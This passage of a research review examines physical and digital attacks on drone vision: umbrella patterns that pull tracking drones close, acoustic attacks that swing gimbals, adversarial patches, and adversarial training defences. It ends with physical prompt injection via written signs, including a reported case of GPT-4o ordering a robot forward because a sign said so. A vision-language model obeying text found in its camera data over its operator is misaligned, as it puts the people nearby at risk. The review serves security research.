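where F is the tracker, z the template, s the search region in the current frame and y the correct box. This is the same calculation as for an image classifier, except that the loss L now measures how far the box is from the right place. Xie and colleagues point out that such attacks worked on recorded video, so no aircraft reacted to the false box.

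Later researchers tried to mislead trackers by placing a television screen, a printed sheet of paper or a projected image in the scene. None of these suits an outdoor attack on a drone, because a small sheet is barely visible from the air, a television is hard to carry, and a projector needs dim light and a flat surface nearby. The researchers aimed to move the box that the tracker draws around its target, or to make the tracker lose the target. An operator can recover from a lost target by selecting it again, but may not get the chance if the drone has flown within the attacker's reach.

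*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022) takes the vehicle's movement into account. The attack assumes that malware is already installed and can read and alter the camera's images before they reach the object detector. Computing each alteration in repeated small steps took about a second per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle, so the researchers trained a neural network to produce it in a single pass. A second program learned by trial and error where a false bounding box would do the most damage, and a third decided at each moment whether to attack, to make the attack harder to notice.

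In one simulation, a drone flew towards a car. It never collided without an attack, but collided in 76% of runs when the malware altered every image. When the malware selected which images to alter, it altered 55% of them and the drone collided in 52% of runs. The slower step-by-step method caused no collisions, even though the researchers allowed it to change the pixels much more. These rates come from 50 runs at the end of training, in the same environment used to train the attack.

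The researchers also tried the method on a DJI Tello, a very small indoor drone, as it followed a bottle. The Tello sent its video over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where the attack program learned during the flight. The drone crashed after the program had trained for ten minutes. One crash shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but the paper gives no crash rate for the real drone. A real attacker would need access to the image stream, and would have to train the attack either beforehand or during the flight.

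### A pattern that keeps pulling

An attacker with an umbrella needs no access to the drone's software, but the umbrella's pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach while computing the pattern. Their program enlarged each training image in steps to imitate the drone moving closer, and added a three-dimensional model of the umbrella to each version. It then adjusted the pattern so that the tracker would place a small, high-confidence box inside the umbrella at every distance.

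The resulting pattern contains smaller and smaller structures. As the drone approaches, finer details become visible and the tracker's box shrinks onto them. When the researchers left out the simulated approach, the pattern for one tracker resembled a standing person. The tracker stayed locked onto that figure, so r remained roughly constant.

The researchers attacked four trackers. Three were versions of SiamRPN with different image-processing networks, and the fourth was MixFormer, which uses the newer transformer design. They filmed four people from a drone in several kinds of outdoor setting, which gave them 23 videos for training and 25 for testing. They computed the patterns using only two of the people and two of the places, so they could test the patterns on new people and places.

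As a control, the researchers also put a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella, at the size that worked best. This control is important because a small picture of the right person might shrink the bounding box without any computed pattern.

| Test videos | Computed pattern | Photograph of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Same people and places as in training | 53.6% | 36.0% |
| New place | 61.8% | 27.3% |
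| New person | 56.6% | 15.0% |
| New person and new place | 34.0% | 12.6% |

These percentages are shares of frames, not flights, averaged over the four trackers. A frame counts as a success if the box lies entirely within the umbrella, is small enough and has a high enough confidence score. The researchers repeated the count with size and confidence limits from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. The strictest limits are hard to meet, so a pattern can bring a drone much closer without scoring near 100%.

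The simulated approach made most of the difference. Patterns computed without it scored 33.9% in familiar conditions, slightly less than the photograph. Even with it, the pattern for one version of SiamRPN scored lower than the photograph, at 35.6% compared with 37.2%. The comparison may also have put the photograph at a disadvantage. The paper counts 96 combinations of 16 photographs and 6 videos. If the researchers paired every photograph with every video, the photograph in most pairs showed a different person or place from the video.

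The score was higher in new places than in familiar ones, probably because some videos were easier than others, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The drop to 34.0% when both the person and the place were new is larger. That condition is the most realistic one for an attacker who cannot choose where a drone will follow them.

A pattern computed for one tracker rarely worked on another. The average score on other trackers was 4.0% with the simulated approach and 13.1% without it. The highest score was 18.2%, for the MixFormer pattern that looks like a person. The pattern that pulls a drone closest is also the least likely to work on a tracker the attacker doesn't know.

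### Pulling a drone by hand

To test the whole loop, the researchers built their own following drone, with an onboard computer, a camera and the four trackers. Rather than flying it, an experimenter carried it along the ground towards the umbrella until the box had returned to its original size, and then measured the distance. They repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same person and place as in the training videos.

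They set three limits for success: 9 metres, where a net gun could capture the drone; 6 metres, where an attacker could use the false obstacles made of light in the DoubleStar study; and 0.5 metres, where the attacker could hit the drone with the umbrella. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres in every attempt, and only one attempt failed to bring it within 6 metres. The two patterns computed with the simulated approach each brought the drone within 0.5 metres in all seven attempts, while the four computed without the simulated approach never did.

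The reported 100% success rates are uncertain because seven successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 59%, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. The one-sided calculation used earlier for crash-free flights gives 65%. The evidence for the 9-metre result is weaker because some attempts began within 9 metres. If the starting points were a metre apart, only three of the seven attempts began beyond that distance, and three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

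The evidence for the effect of the simulated approach is much stronger. For each of the two trackers, the drone came within 0.5 metres in all seven attempts that used the simulated approach and in none of the seven that didn't. If the simulation had made no difference, a split this complete in its favour would occur by chance about once in 3,400 comparisons. The result also fits the geometry, since a constant r can't pull a drone all the way in.

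A test in which the experimenter carries the drone still leaves out much of what happens in flight. The experimenter moved steadily and stopped when the box was the right size, while a flying drone can overshoot, tilt its camera or blur the picture, and its obstacle avoidance could stop it. The test therefore shows where the tracker's error would lead a drone steered by the tracker's output, but not how often a real flight would end there.

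### Three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then tested their umbrellas on three commercial drones without inside knowledge of their trackers: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Only the umbrella with the human-like MixFormer pattern worked, and it worked on all three. The researchers flew each drone ten times, while an observer walked alongside and used markers on the ground to estimate its distance.

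| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within | Already within | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within | Already within | 80% |

The paper labels the last column "crash", but the stated criterion is that the drone came within arm's length. In one demonstration, the attacker hit the HoverAir with the umbrella. In another, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after the umbrella had drawn it closer. The rates are rough because there were only ten flights per drone. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 26% and 88%, so the difference between the Neo and the HoverAir could easily be due to chance.

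The drones' different starting distances explain only part of the difference in results. To come within 0.5 metres from 12 metres, the Mini 4 Pro would have needed a box at about 4% of its expected length, while a box at 25% was enough for the two smaller drones. But the Mini 4 Pro came within 6 metres, which takes a box at 50%, in only three flights. Xie and colleagues suspect that the smaller drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of the tracker. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, so it had nothing else on board to check the camera against.

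The umbrella's particular pattern probably caused the drones to approach. An ordinary umbrella could in principle have a similar effect, because if the tracker put its box around the whole umbrella instead of the taller person behind it, the target would appear smaller and the drone would move closer. The researchers tested a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted in ten tests. Another of their printed umbrellas, which had a very similar range of colours, also failed. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's screen showed the tracker's box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella as the drone flew towards the attacker.

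However, the paper doesn't report testing the commercial drones with a printed photograph, the most important control for the pattern that worked. That pattern looks like a small standing person, so a simple picture of a person might have worked as well. If so, an attacker would need no knowledge of machine learning, and the weakness would be easier to exploit than the paper suggests.

The attack also depends on how the person holds the umbrella. In digital tests, the pattern tolerated an aiming error of about 10° but was much weaker at 30°. Crouching behind the umbrella seemed to help because it hid the rest of the body. Versions of the pattern computed to evade particular consistency checks set off fewer alarms than the original in digital tests. Few people seemed to find the pattern suspicious. In a survey of 200 people, only 10 picked it as the most suspicious of nine umbrellas. The person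 holding the umbrella may have good reason to want to bring the drone down, for example if a stalker is flying it.

### Sound that makes the tracker change target

FlyTrap shrinks the box around the right person, while Banshee, the sound attack by Li and colleagues, moves the box to someone else. The gyroscope in the camera's stabilising mount contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound near the mass's natural frequency makes it swing even when the camera is still. The mount's electronics sample the sensor much less often than the mass swings, so the fast vibration looks like a slow back-and-forth rotation, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly. The mount then turns the camera to cancel this false rotation.

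A simple swing would bring the camera back to where it started, so the researchers adjusted the timing of the sound whenever the camera began to turn the wrong way. This made the small turns add up in one direction. On an industrial drone's mount, one second of sound turned the camera by about 16° at half power and 36° at full power, with little variation over 100 trials.

A turn like this can cause tracking errors because trackers rely on objects moving only a little between frames. Suppose the drone is following someone 10 metres away, with another person standing 1.5 metres to the right. The fastest turn in the simulation of this mount was about 135° a second. At 30 frames a second, that is 4.5° per frame, which makes everyone appear to jump about 0.8 metres to the left. The second person is now 0.7 metres from the target's predicted position, while the target is 0.8 metres from it, so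 a tracker that picks the nearest match switches to the wrong person.

At 60 frames a second, the jump is only 0.4 metres and the right person is still the closest. Li and colleagues also found that the attack was less successful at higher frame rates. Trackers that compare appearance are also vulnerable, because they search only near the previous box and may penalise matches far from its centre.

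Li and colleagues ran the simulations with PX4 connected to Gazebo and gave the simulated mounts the responses they had measured on two real ones. The second person or vehicle was always 1 to 2 metres away or in the next lane. They tested five trackers: SORT and UCMCTrack, which rely mainly on motion, and KCF, SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN, which also compare appearance. In the table, the first figure is the share of trials in which the tracker switched to the wrong target, and the second also includes trials in which it lost both.

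| Condition | SORT | UCMCTrack | KCF | SiamRPN | DaSiamRPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.1% / 24% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Strong wind, no attack | 0% / 75% | 6% / 6% | 17.6% / 17.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Attack on industrial drone's mount | 59.3% / 94.4% | 68.5% / 92.6% | 70.3% / 94.4% | 83.3% / 88.9% | 92.6% / 98.1% |
| Attack on consumer drone's mount | 55.6% / 96.3% | 61.1% / 87.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% | 90.2% / 93.1% | 97.2% / 100% |

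Switches are better evidence of the attack's effect than the combined figure. Strong wind alone made SORT lose its target in 75% of trials, so the sound may not be the cause when a target is lost under attack. The paper calls switching without an attack negligible, which is true for most of the trackers but not for SORT in calm air or KCF in wind. Even so, the attack caused far more switches with every tracker.

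Features meant to make trackers more robust did not help. DaSiamRPN, which was designed to ignore similar-looking objects, switched to the wrong target most often. UCMCTrack compensates for camera movement but switched more often than the simpler SORT. Li and colleagues explain that these trackers are less likely to lose track entirely, so they follow the wrong target instead of none.

In tests on SORT and SiamRPN, planned camera movements made the tracker switch to the other object in 72.9% of trials, while simply turning the camera towards that object at full speed caused a switch in 50.3%. The attacker didn't need to know the exact tracker. When an attack on SiamRPN was planned using SORT as a stand-in, the switch rate fell from 94.0% to 78.0%. This drop is much smaller than for the FlyTrap patterns, probably because nearly all trackers assume small movements between frames.

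The success rates reported for this research have changed between publications. *WIP* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of drones that follow people, reported that exploiting sensor errors and an unstable camera mount raised the success rate from 47% to 95%. For Banshee, *Poster* (Li, Brewington and colleagues) gave a simulated success rate of 98.3% in the abstract but 96.1% in the main text. The full paper replaces both with the combined figure of 93.6%.

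The full paper reports that the tracker switched or lost its target in 95.5% of real tests, but its table adds up to 104 of 110 trials, or 94.5%. The tracker switched target in 87 trials, or 79.1%. In 100 of the 110 trials, the drone stood on a raised platform instead of flying. Half of these used a vibrating device attached to the mount, and the other half a loudspeaker. The results were similar, so the sound can work through the air.

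Only ten trials took place in flight, with the industrial drone hovering at about 5 metres and using its own built-in tracker. The tracker switched to the other person in six trials and lost its target in two more. This is the best evidence that the attack works on a commercial product, but with so few trials the true switch rate could be between 26% and 88%. The researchers also fixed the device to the mount before take-off. The paper's reviewers noted that the flights involved few targets and controlled conditions.

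The attack is hard to carry out in practice. The attacker has to measure an identical mount in advance, track the drone and both people in three dimensions, and know which way the camera is pointing. The attack also works best when the two people are lined up with the direction in which the mount turns most easily, so the other person has to be in the right place. Li and colleagues conclude from the loudspeaker trials that the attack doesn't need physical access to the drone, but the speaker was only about 10 centimetres below the camera. They suggest that long-range sound emitters or lasers could work from more than 100 metres away, but they didn't test either against a tracker. An attacker on the ground would also have to keep the beam on a moving drone.

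## Learned flight policies: attacks on them and training against attack

A person-following drone uses a fixed rule to turn the tracker's box into movement. In other drones, a neural network handles more of this process, either estimating a position for the controller to follow or producing the flight command itself. A false output then passes through fewer steps before it moves the aircraft. Researchers have also tried to make these networks more resistant to attacks by including attacks in their training.

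### From an image to a command

DroNet, a 2018 network, takes one camera image and outputs a steering angle and the probability of a collision. According to *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018), the flight software smooths both numbers over time. It uses the steering angle to turn the drone and the collision probability to set its forward speed.

The smoothing limits the effect of a single false image. Suppose each new image contributes 30% of the smoothed value and the previous smoothed value contributes the rest. One image that falsely gives a collision probability of 1 raises the smoothed value from 0 to 0.3, but five in a row raise it to 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

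*An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) reports that DroNet's steering examples came from a dataset for self-driving cars and its collision examples from a bicycle dataset recorded in Zürich, so none of its training data came from drones.

A network can also estimate a pose, meaning a position and an orientation. PULP-Frontnet, made for the very small Crazyflie drone, takes a 160 by 96 pixel image and estimates how far away a person is, how far to the side, how high, and which way they are facing, so that the drone can follow them.

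Some newer policies produce commands that control the motors much more directly. The network in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) converts a 64-by-64-pixel depth image and the drone's estimated state into total thrust and three rotation rates. These commands bypass the autopilot's usual cap on velocity. Some policies also take instructions in words, so written signs are another possible means of attack.

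Image-to-command policies now work on real aircraft. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a drone received a picture and had to fly to where its camera would see the same view. The policy was trained only in simulation, but it succeeded in 84% of 25 indoor flights despite the loss of about 31% of the video frames. It ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card and sent commands to the drone by radio.

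In *SkyDreamer* (2025), the network that finds gates for a racing drone kept mistaking one part of the surroundings for a gate, and the team had to cover that part. The drone completed 25 laps in a row despite occasional smaller errors of this kind. Such errors are closer to an attack than lost frames are. If an ordinary object can resemble a gate by chance, someone could probably design one that does so more reliably.

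### The attacks on DroNet

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the highest score moves to a wrong label, but DroNet outputs continuous numbers, so the attacker has to decide how large an error counts as a success. Tian and colleagues set such a threshold in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022) and used two white-box attacks that change the image data. Lecture slides by Marcello (2025) with the same title reproduce the paper's methods and figures.

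The faster attack calculates how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle and the collision probability. It selects the most influential pixels and makes each one slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the sum of the two outputs. This takes about 0.1 seconds per image. The slower attack takes 7.4 seconds and looks for the smallest change δ that satisfies

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≥ τ,

where F(x) is the pair of outputs for image x and τ is the error the attacker wants. With τ at 0.5, the slower attack succeeded on 98.45% of images. Changes that a person would hardly notice could move the collision probability from 0 to 1.

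Both attacks by Tian and colleagues are untargeted in the usual sense, because the attacker doesn't choose whether the drone turns left or right, or whether it stops or speeds up. They call the slower attack targeted, but τ sets only the size of the error. The tests were open-loop, and on the hardware used, the slower attack would have been far too slow to alter a live video stream.

### A patch on a second drone

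In 2023, Hanfeld and colleagues attacked PULP-Frontnet with their flying patch, which a second drone could carry in front of the first. For each false position pₖ that they wanted the network to report, they looked for a placement Tₖ in the victim's image, and for a single patch P that worked with all the placements. They minimised

L(P, T) = average over images C of Σₖ ‖pₖ − f(place(C, P, Tₖ))‖,

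where f is the network and "place" pastes the patch into the image. Each placement consists of a size and a position. The researchers kept the rotation at zero because an ordinary drone can't hover while tilted to one side.

The pasting step is differentiable, so gradients can be used to adjust both the patch's pixels and its placement. Joint optimisation adjusts both after every batch of images. It is fast but can settle on a placement that is better only than those close to it. A slower method improves the patch with the placements fixed, then tries 20 placements, 19 of them from random starting points, and keeps the best. A hybrid method starts with joint optimisation and then searches for better placements. It gave the lowest error but took about 30 times as long as joint optimisation alone.

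That work used only still images. Later the same year, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) added real flights and more patches, which the carrier could show one at a time by turning. The study did not use a flight simulator. On images not used in the optimisation, three patches gave the attacker much better control than one, and five improved it only slightly further.

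The researchers also tested whether the patches still worked on a network with rounded parameters. Developers routinely round parameters to fit a network onto a small processor. With the slower method, a patch computed for the original network had an average loss of 0.192 on the rounded one, four times the 0.048 of a patch computed for the rounded network. With joint optimisation, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.052 and 0.046. An attacker with a slightly different copy of the network may therefore lose much of the effect or very little, depending on how they compute the patch.

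In the flights, the attacking drone carried two printed patches and tried to lead the victim along a smooth path that curved as far as 0.5 metres to either side.

| In front of the victim | Victim's average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| A person only | 0.57 m |
| The attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Both | 0.34 m |

These distances are poor evidence of control. A drone that hovered at the middle of the path would never be more than 0.5 metres from it. If the path was a sine wave, the hovering drone's average distance would be about 0.32 metres, slightly better than the best result in the table. Hanfeld and colleagues also explain that the lower error with both present was partly luck, because the person distracted the victim drone in the second half of the flight and happened to walk in a way that brought it closer to the path. The printed sheet caused so much drag that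 the attacking drone had to fly slowly. The flights show that a patch can draw a drone away from the person it should follow, but they don't show the "full control" that the researchers describe.

Researchers have since extended the idea to other machines. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle in front of a self-driving car carries a patch meant to lead the car along a different route, which requires influence over many rounds of perception and steering. In tests with a small model car, the patch caused a clear and sustained change in steering. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes patterned cubes and cylinders that mislead a robot arm's image-to-command policy from many angles. Patterns computed in simulation worked only slightly less well on real objects. But a robot arm usually works at close range in one room, so the result may not hold for a drone outdoors.

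### How trial and reward train a policy

DroNet learned from images with recorded answers. For many flight tasks no such answers exist, so developers use reinforcement learning. The policy flies in a simulator, receives a reward or penalty after each command, and gradually changes to collect more reward. It aims to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

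Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a policy in AirSim. The simulated drone had to fly past obstacles to a goal 20 metres ahead. The policy received the five latest depth images and the distance and direction to the goal, then set the drone's forward speed and rate of turn. The drone earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 2 for crashing. It also earned bonuses at checkpoints and small rewards as it made progress.

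A crash usually results from commands several steps earlier, so the method has to spread the penalty back over them. If γ is 0.99, a crash ten steps later still counts as −2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −1.8. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the discounted total of future rewards for any combination of situation and command. The training program adjusts the policy towards commands that the critic rates more highly. It also adds random noise to the commands, so that the drone sometimes finds better ones.

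A policy learns what its rewards encourage, which may not be what its designers wanted. In the racing study with random obstacles, a reward for avoiding objects encouraged the drone to fly around the gates rather than through them, because a gate is also an object. Similarly, if no attack occurs in training, the policy gets no reward for learning to resist one.

Developers vary the simulated images so that the policy will cope with a real camera. In *Crazyflow* (2026), researchers reconstructed a room from ten minutes of phone video and trained a policy in the reconstruction to imitate a conventional controller. They varied the brightness, contrast, camera position and camera delay. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dutta, Gupta and colleagues trained a policy first on routes from a planning program, then on increasingly difficult courses.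 Trained with similar random variation, the policy could fly outdoors with a drone and obstacles that were not used in training.

The resulting policies can tolerate noise better than conventional software. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), random visual noise cut the reward of learned policies by 25% to 27% and that of conventional controllers by 37% to 39%. In *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), realistic errors in stereo depth only slightly hurt the performance of an image-to-command policy, but greatly hurt that of a policy that relied on a separate program to find the gap. However, in early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no protection against changes chosen to mislead the model.

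### An obstacle course under attack

Hickling and colleagues tested this kind of weakness with a digital, white-box attack. They changed the depth images by applying, up to 20 times, the one-step method described earlier for adversarial examples.

The researchers counted an attack on a single decision as successful if it changed the rate of turn by at least 30° per second, a third of the possible range. The highest success rate was 61%, though another passage of the paper gives 68%. The policy also receives the direction to the goal, which can partly counteract a false image. When the drone was 1.5 metres from a column, the attack changed the rate of turn by about 62° per second for most directions to the goal. At 3 metres the change was about 25° per second, and at 1 metre there was none. The researchers suggest that when the obstacle fills the picture, there are no edges for the attack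 to exploit.

One false turn rarely causes a crash because the drone can correct it at the next step. In the course test, the researchers therefore attacked five steps in a row, starting at a random moment.

| Condition | Share of courses completed |
|---|---|
| Obstacle-avoidance aid on, no attack | 97% |
| Aid off, no attack | 80% |
| Aid off, attack | 35% |

According to the abstract, the attack reduced completion from 97% to 35%, but only the unattacked flights had the aid, which adds a turn away from any nearby obstacle using the obstacle's known position in the simulator. The researchers switched it off in the attacked flights because they assumed that a drone under attack couldn't locate obstacles. Without the aid, completion was 80% before the attack, so a fair estimate of the attack's own effect is the fall from 80% to 35%, which is still large for an attack lasting only five steps.

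The result is hard to apply to cameras because the depth images came from a simulated laser scanner and the attack changed them after the simulator had produced them. To have the same effect on a camera-based drone, an attacker would have to change the camera images so that the depth software produced exactly these errors. The changes may also have been larger than they looked. The images represent distances from 0 to 100 metres, so a step of 1/255 of the range, which the paper treats as visually undetectable, is about 0.4 metres. Twenty such steps in the same direction, with no overall limit, could add up to almost 8 metres.

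### Explanation values as an alarm

Hickling and colleagues also tried to detect the attack by monitoring SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to see how much each input contributed to each of the policy's commands. SHAP values are based on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed.

Suppose the policy has only two inputs, the direction to the goal and the depth image. With neither, it flies straight. With only the direction, it turns left at 10° per second; with only the image, it turns right at 30°; and with both, it turns right at 26°. Adding the image shifts the turn to the right by 30° if it is added first and by 36° if it is added second, so the image's value is the average, 33° to the right. Adding the direction shifts the turn to the left by 10° if it is added first and by 4° if it is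 added second, so its value is 7° to the left. The two values add up to the actual turn, 33 − 7 = 26° to the right.

The exact calculation would require evaluating every possible combination of inputs, and the five depth images contain 163,840 pixels. The researchers therefore used an approximation that traces the output back through the network's layers and compares the result with a set of reference images. In normal flight, the largest values lay along the edges of obstacles. The researchers expected an attack to make these edges less important and pixels with little relation to the obstacle more important.

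Their first detector treats the values for all the pixels as pictures and looks for unusual patterns. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked inputs, it classified 80% correctly. Calculating the values took 13 to 21 seconds per decision, far too long for a flying drone. The second detector uses only 48 values from a layer inside the policy network and monitors how they change over ten steps. It was correct in 91% of cases and took about 0.02 seconds.

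Even if the detector were right about 91% of normal inputs, it would raise about nine false alarms in every 100 decisions on ordinary flights, where attacks are rare. The researchers' program stops the drone at an alarm, so most flights would end early. They had no method for finding the correct command after an alarm.

The attacker in these tests used the policy's gradient to change the command but did not try to evade the detector by keeping the explanation values normal. The first detector had also been trained on examples of the same attack at the same strength. The 80% and 91% may not hold against an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows about the detector looks for a change that misleads the policy while keeping the explanation values normal.

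### Training as a contest

Adversarial training aims to make the policy itself harder to mislead. It treats training as a game between two players. The policy π tries to maximise the total reward, while an adversary changes what the policy observes in order to minimise it:

max over π, min over δ₀, δ₁, … of the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ, where aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ) and no entry of δₜ exceeds ε.

Here oₜ is the correct observation at step t (such as a depth image), aₜ is the command, and δₜ is the adversary's change to the observation. The adversary can make a wall look farther away but can't move it, because the simulator calculates the drone's movement and reward from the true scene. The limit ε is needed because an adversary that could replace the whole image would leave the policy nothing to learn from.

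*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) traces this formulation to Zhang and colleagues, who trained policies by improving the attack and the policy in turn. A round of training might run as follows. The simulator produces an image, and the program calculates how each pixel affects the policy's loss. It then changes the image in N small steps:

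o ← Proj[o + (ε/N)·sign(∇L)].

"Proj" moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. With ε at 0.04 and four steps, each pixel changes by 0.01 per step. The policy chooses a command from the changed image, and the simulator moves the drone and gives the reward. After many repetitions of this process, the program adjusts the policy to earn more reward under attack. In the next round, the program calculates new image changes for the adjusted policy, because the old ones may no longer work.

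*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses this update and raises ε gradually during training. If the adversary were strong from the start, an untrained policy might crash on nearly every flight and learn very little.

Training of this kind can make a drone more cautious. Suppose a drone needs 1.8 metres to stop and brakes when a wall appears 2 metres away. If the adversary can make the wall look 0.5 metres farther away, the drone starts braking at a true distance of 1.5 metres and hits it. To stop in time despite this shift, the drone has to brake when the wall appears 2.3 metres away. In normal flight it then stops 0.5 metres from the wall instead of 0.2, and it may no longer fit through narrow gaps. An attacker who can shift the apparent distance by 1 metre, twice the training limit, can still cause a crash.

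### What the training achieves and costs

Training against attack brought only a small benefit in the DroNet study, where Tian and colleagues computed attacked images for the original network and retrained it on them. According to the figures in Marcello's slides, this reduced the slower attack's success rate from 98.45% to 92.15% at τ = 0.5, while training time rose from 4.1 to 16.5 hours. The study's algorithm includes only one round of attack and retraining, and the attacker could then look for new weaknesses in the retrained network. More rounds might have helped, but each would have taken more time.

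Another defence in the same study, defensive distillation, trained a new network to imitate the original network's outputs and some of its internal values. At τ = 0.25, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.93% to 61.24% at its best setting, compared with 97.61% for adversarial training, and took 8.5 hours. However, the method is meant to make the network's gradients smaller, and the attack relies on them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the attack's search harder rather than from reducing the network's weaknesses.

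A study of a camera-guided ground robot gives some evidence that training against attack can worsen performance in normal conditions. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained the robot in a simulated maze with areas where the camera image turned black. This training improved its navigation when the camera failed but generally made it worse when the camera worked. The black areas appeared at random places, so this was a much weaker adversary than one that computes its changes. The researchers also cite work by Korkmaz, who argues that policies from ordinary training can be more robust than those from leading adversarial methods.

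Recent studies on drones have mostly used adversaries that control wind or sensor readings rather than images. In *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026), a drone learned to land at sea with help from a robot arm while an adversary controlled the wind. Compared with training in random wind, this produced more cautious and slightly slower landings, which succeeded more often in unfamiliar conditions and rougher seas. Training took no longer overall, so the fourfold increase for DroNet is not a general rule, although wind is much simpler for an adversary to control than thousands of pixels.

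Training against an adversary can also help developers find weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft's landing controller and an adversary in turn. The adversary exposed weaknesses that random disturbances had not. The researchers report only early signs that the resulting controller was more robust, and say that longer training would be needed.

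Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, criticise adversarial training for the amount of training it needs and because the resulting policy works only against the kinds of attack used in training. In their alternative for drones, a "teacher" network in simulation receives data on which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The teacher condenses this information and the drone's estimated state into a short description, from which the policy learns to fly. A "student" network then learns to produce the same description from recent sensor data alone, since the simulator's information about attacks is not available on a real drone. The sensor data can reveal an attack, for example if the position suddenly jumps while the measured speed stays the same.

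Dash and colleagues report that ARMOR takes fewer resources to train than adversarial training and works better against attacks not seen in training. For instance, a policy trained on false satellite positions stayed effective when the attack affected another sensor. Their threat model includes false optical flow, but the policy receives positions, speeds and angles rather than images, so the results don't show whether the method would work against a patch or a changed depth image.

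ARMOR's protection also depends on where the attack enters. *ASGARD*, which protects a policy's commands rather than its images, includes a test of ARMOR against an attacker who changes one command after the policy issues it. ARMOR completed 50% of missions, slightly more than the 40% completed by an unprotected policy. When the attacker changed all four commands, both failed every time.

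## Written signs as attacks on drones guided by vision-language models

The policies in the previous section mostly turn images and sensor readings into numbers. Developers can use a vision-language model, which also works with text, for choices that are hard to program, such as which of two roofs is safer for an emergency landing. But because the model can read, an attacker can try to influence these choices with a written sign.

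### Why a model may follow a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the common design of these models with one formula:

answer = L(V(image), T(prompt)).

V converts the image into numbers, T does the same for the operator's prompt, and L, a language model, produces an answer from both. The words on a sign enter through V, but L combines them with the operator's words in one calculation, and nothing in the formula gives the operator's words priority. Training can teach a model to treat the two differently, but this learned tendency may fail.

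An indirect prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in its data as an instruction. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) credit Greshake and colleagues with first formalising the idea, for language models that process outside data such as documents. On a drone, the data includes the camera's images.

A person can read a sign, whereas an adversarial patch usually looks meaningless. An attacker needs only the model's answers to find a sign that works, while computing a patch normally requires the parameters of the victim model or of a substitute. A sign can also make the model choose the wrong action after it has recognised an obstacle correctly. In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave commands to a small ground robot with another vehicle in its way. The model's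 explanation mentioned the vehicle and the risk of a collision, but cited a sign on the vehicle as evidence that moving forward was safe, and the model told the robot to proceed.

### Searching for the wording and the appearance

An obvious command on a sign often fails. Burbano and colleagues show a driving model that correctly stopped for pedestrians despite two signs urging it on. When the researchers changed only the colours of one sign, the model told the car to proceed. They therefore search for wording and appearance together:

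maximise over π the number of images Iᵢ for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) is the attacker's answer,

where f is the model, p the operator's prompt, π one combination of wording and appearance, and g the step that adds the sign to the image. The attacker is black-box but knows the drone's task and prompt, and can query the same model beforehand.

The search uses trial and error because gradients can't be computed without the model's parameters. A second language model first generates short phrases, using the results of earlier attempts as feedback. Another program then tries combinations of phrase and colour, focusing on the kinds that worked on the most images.

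The attacker can't know exactly where the drone will be when it sees the sign, so the search uses many images. Athalye and colleagues averaged over many transformations of a pattern for the same reason. In the landing task, signs made for a single view succeeded in 84% of tests on that view but only 48% on new images. A sign made for many views succeeded in 73% of tests on those views and 71% on new images.

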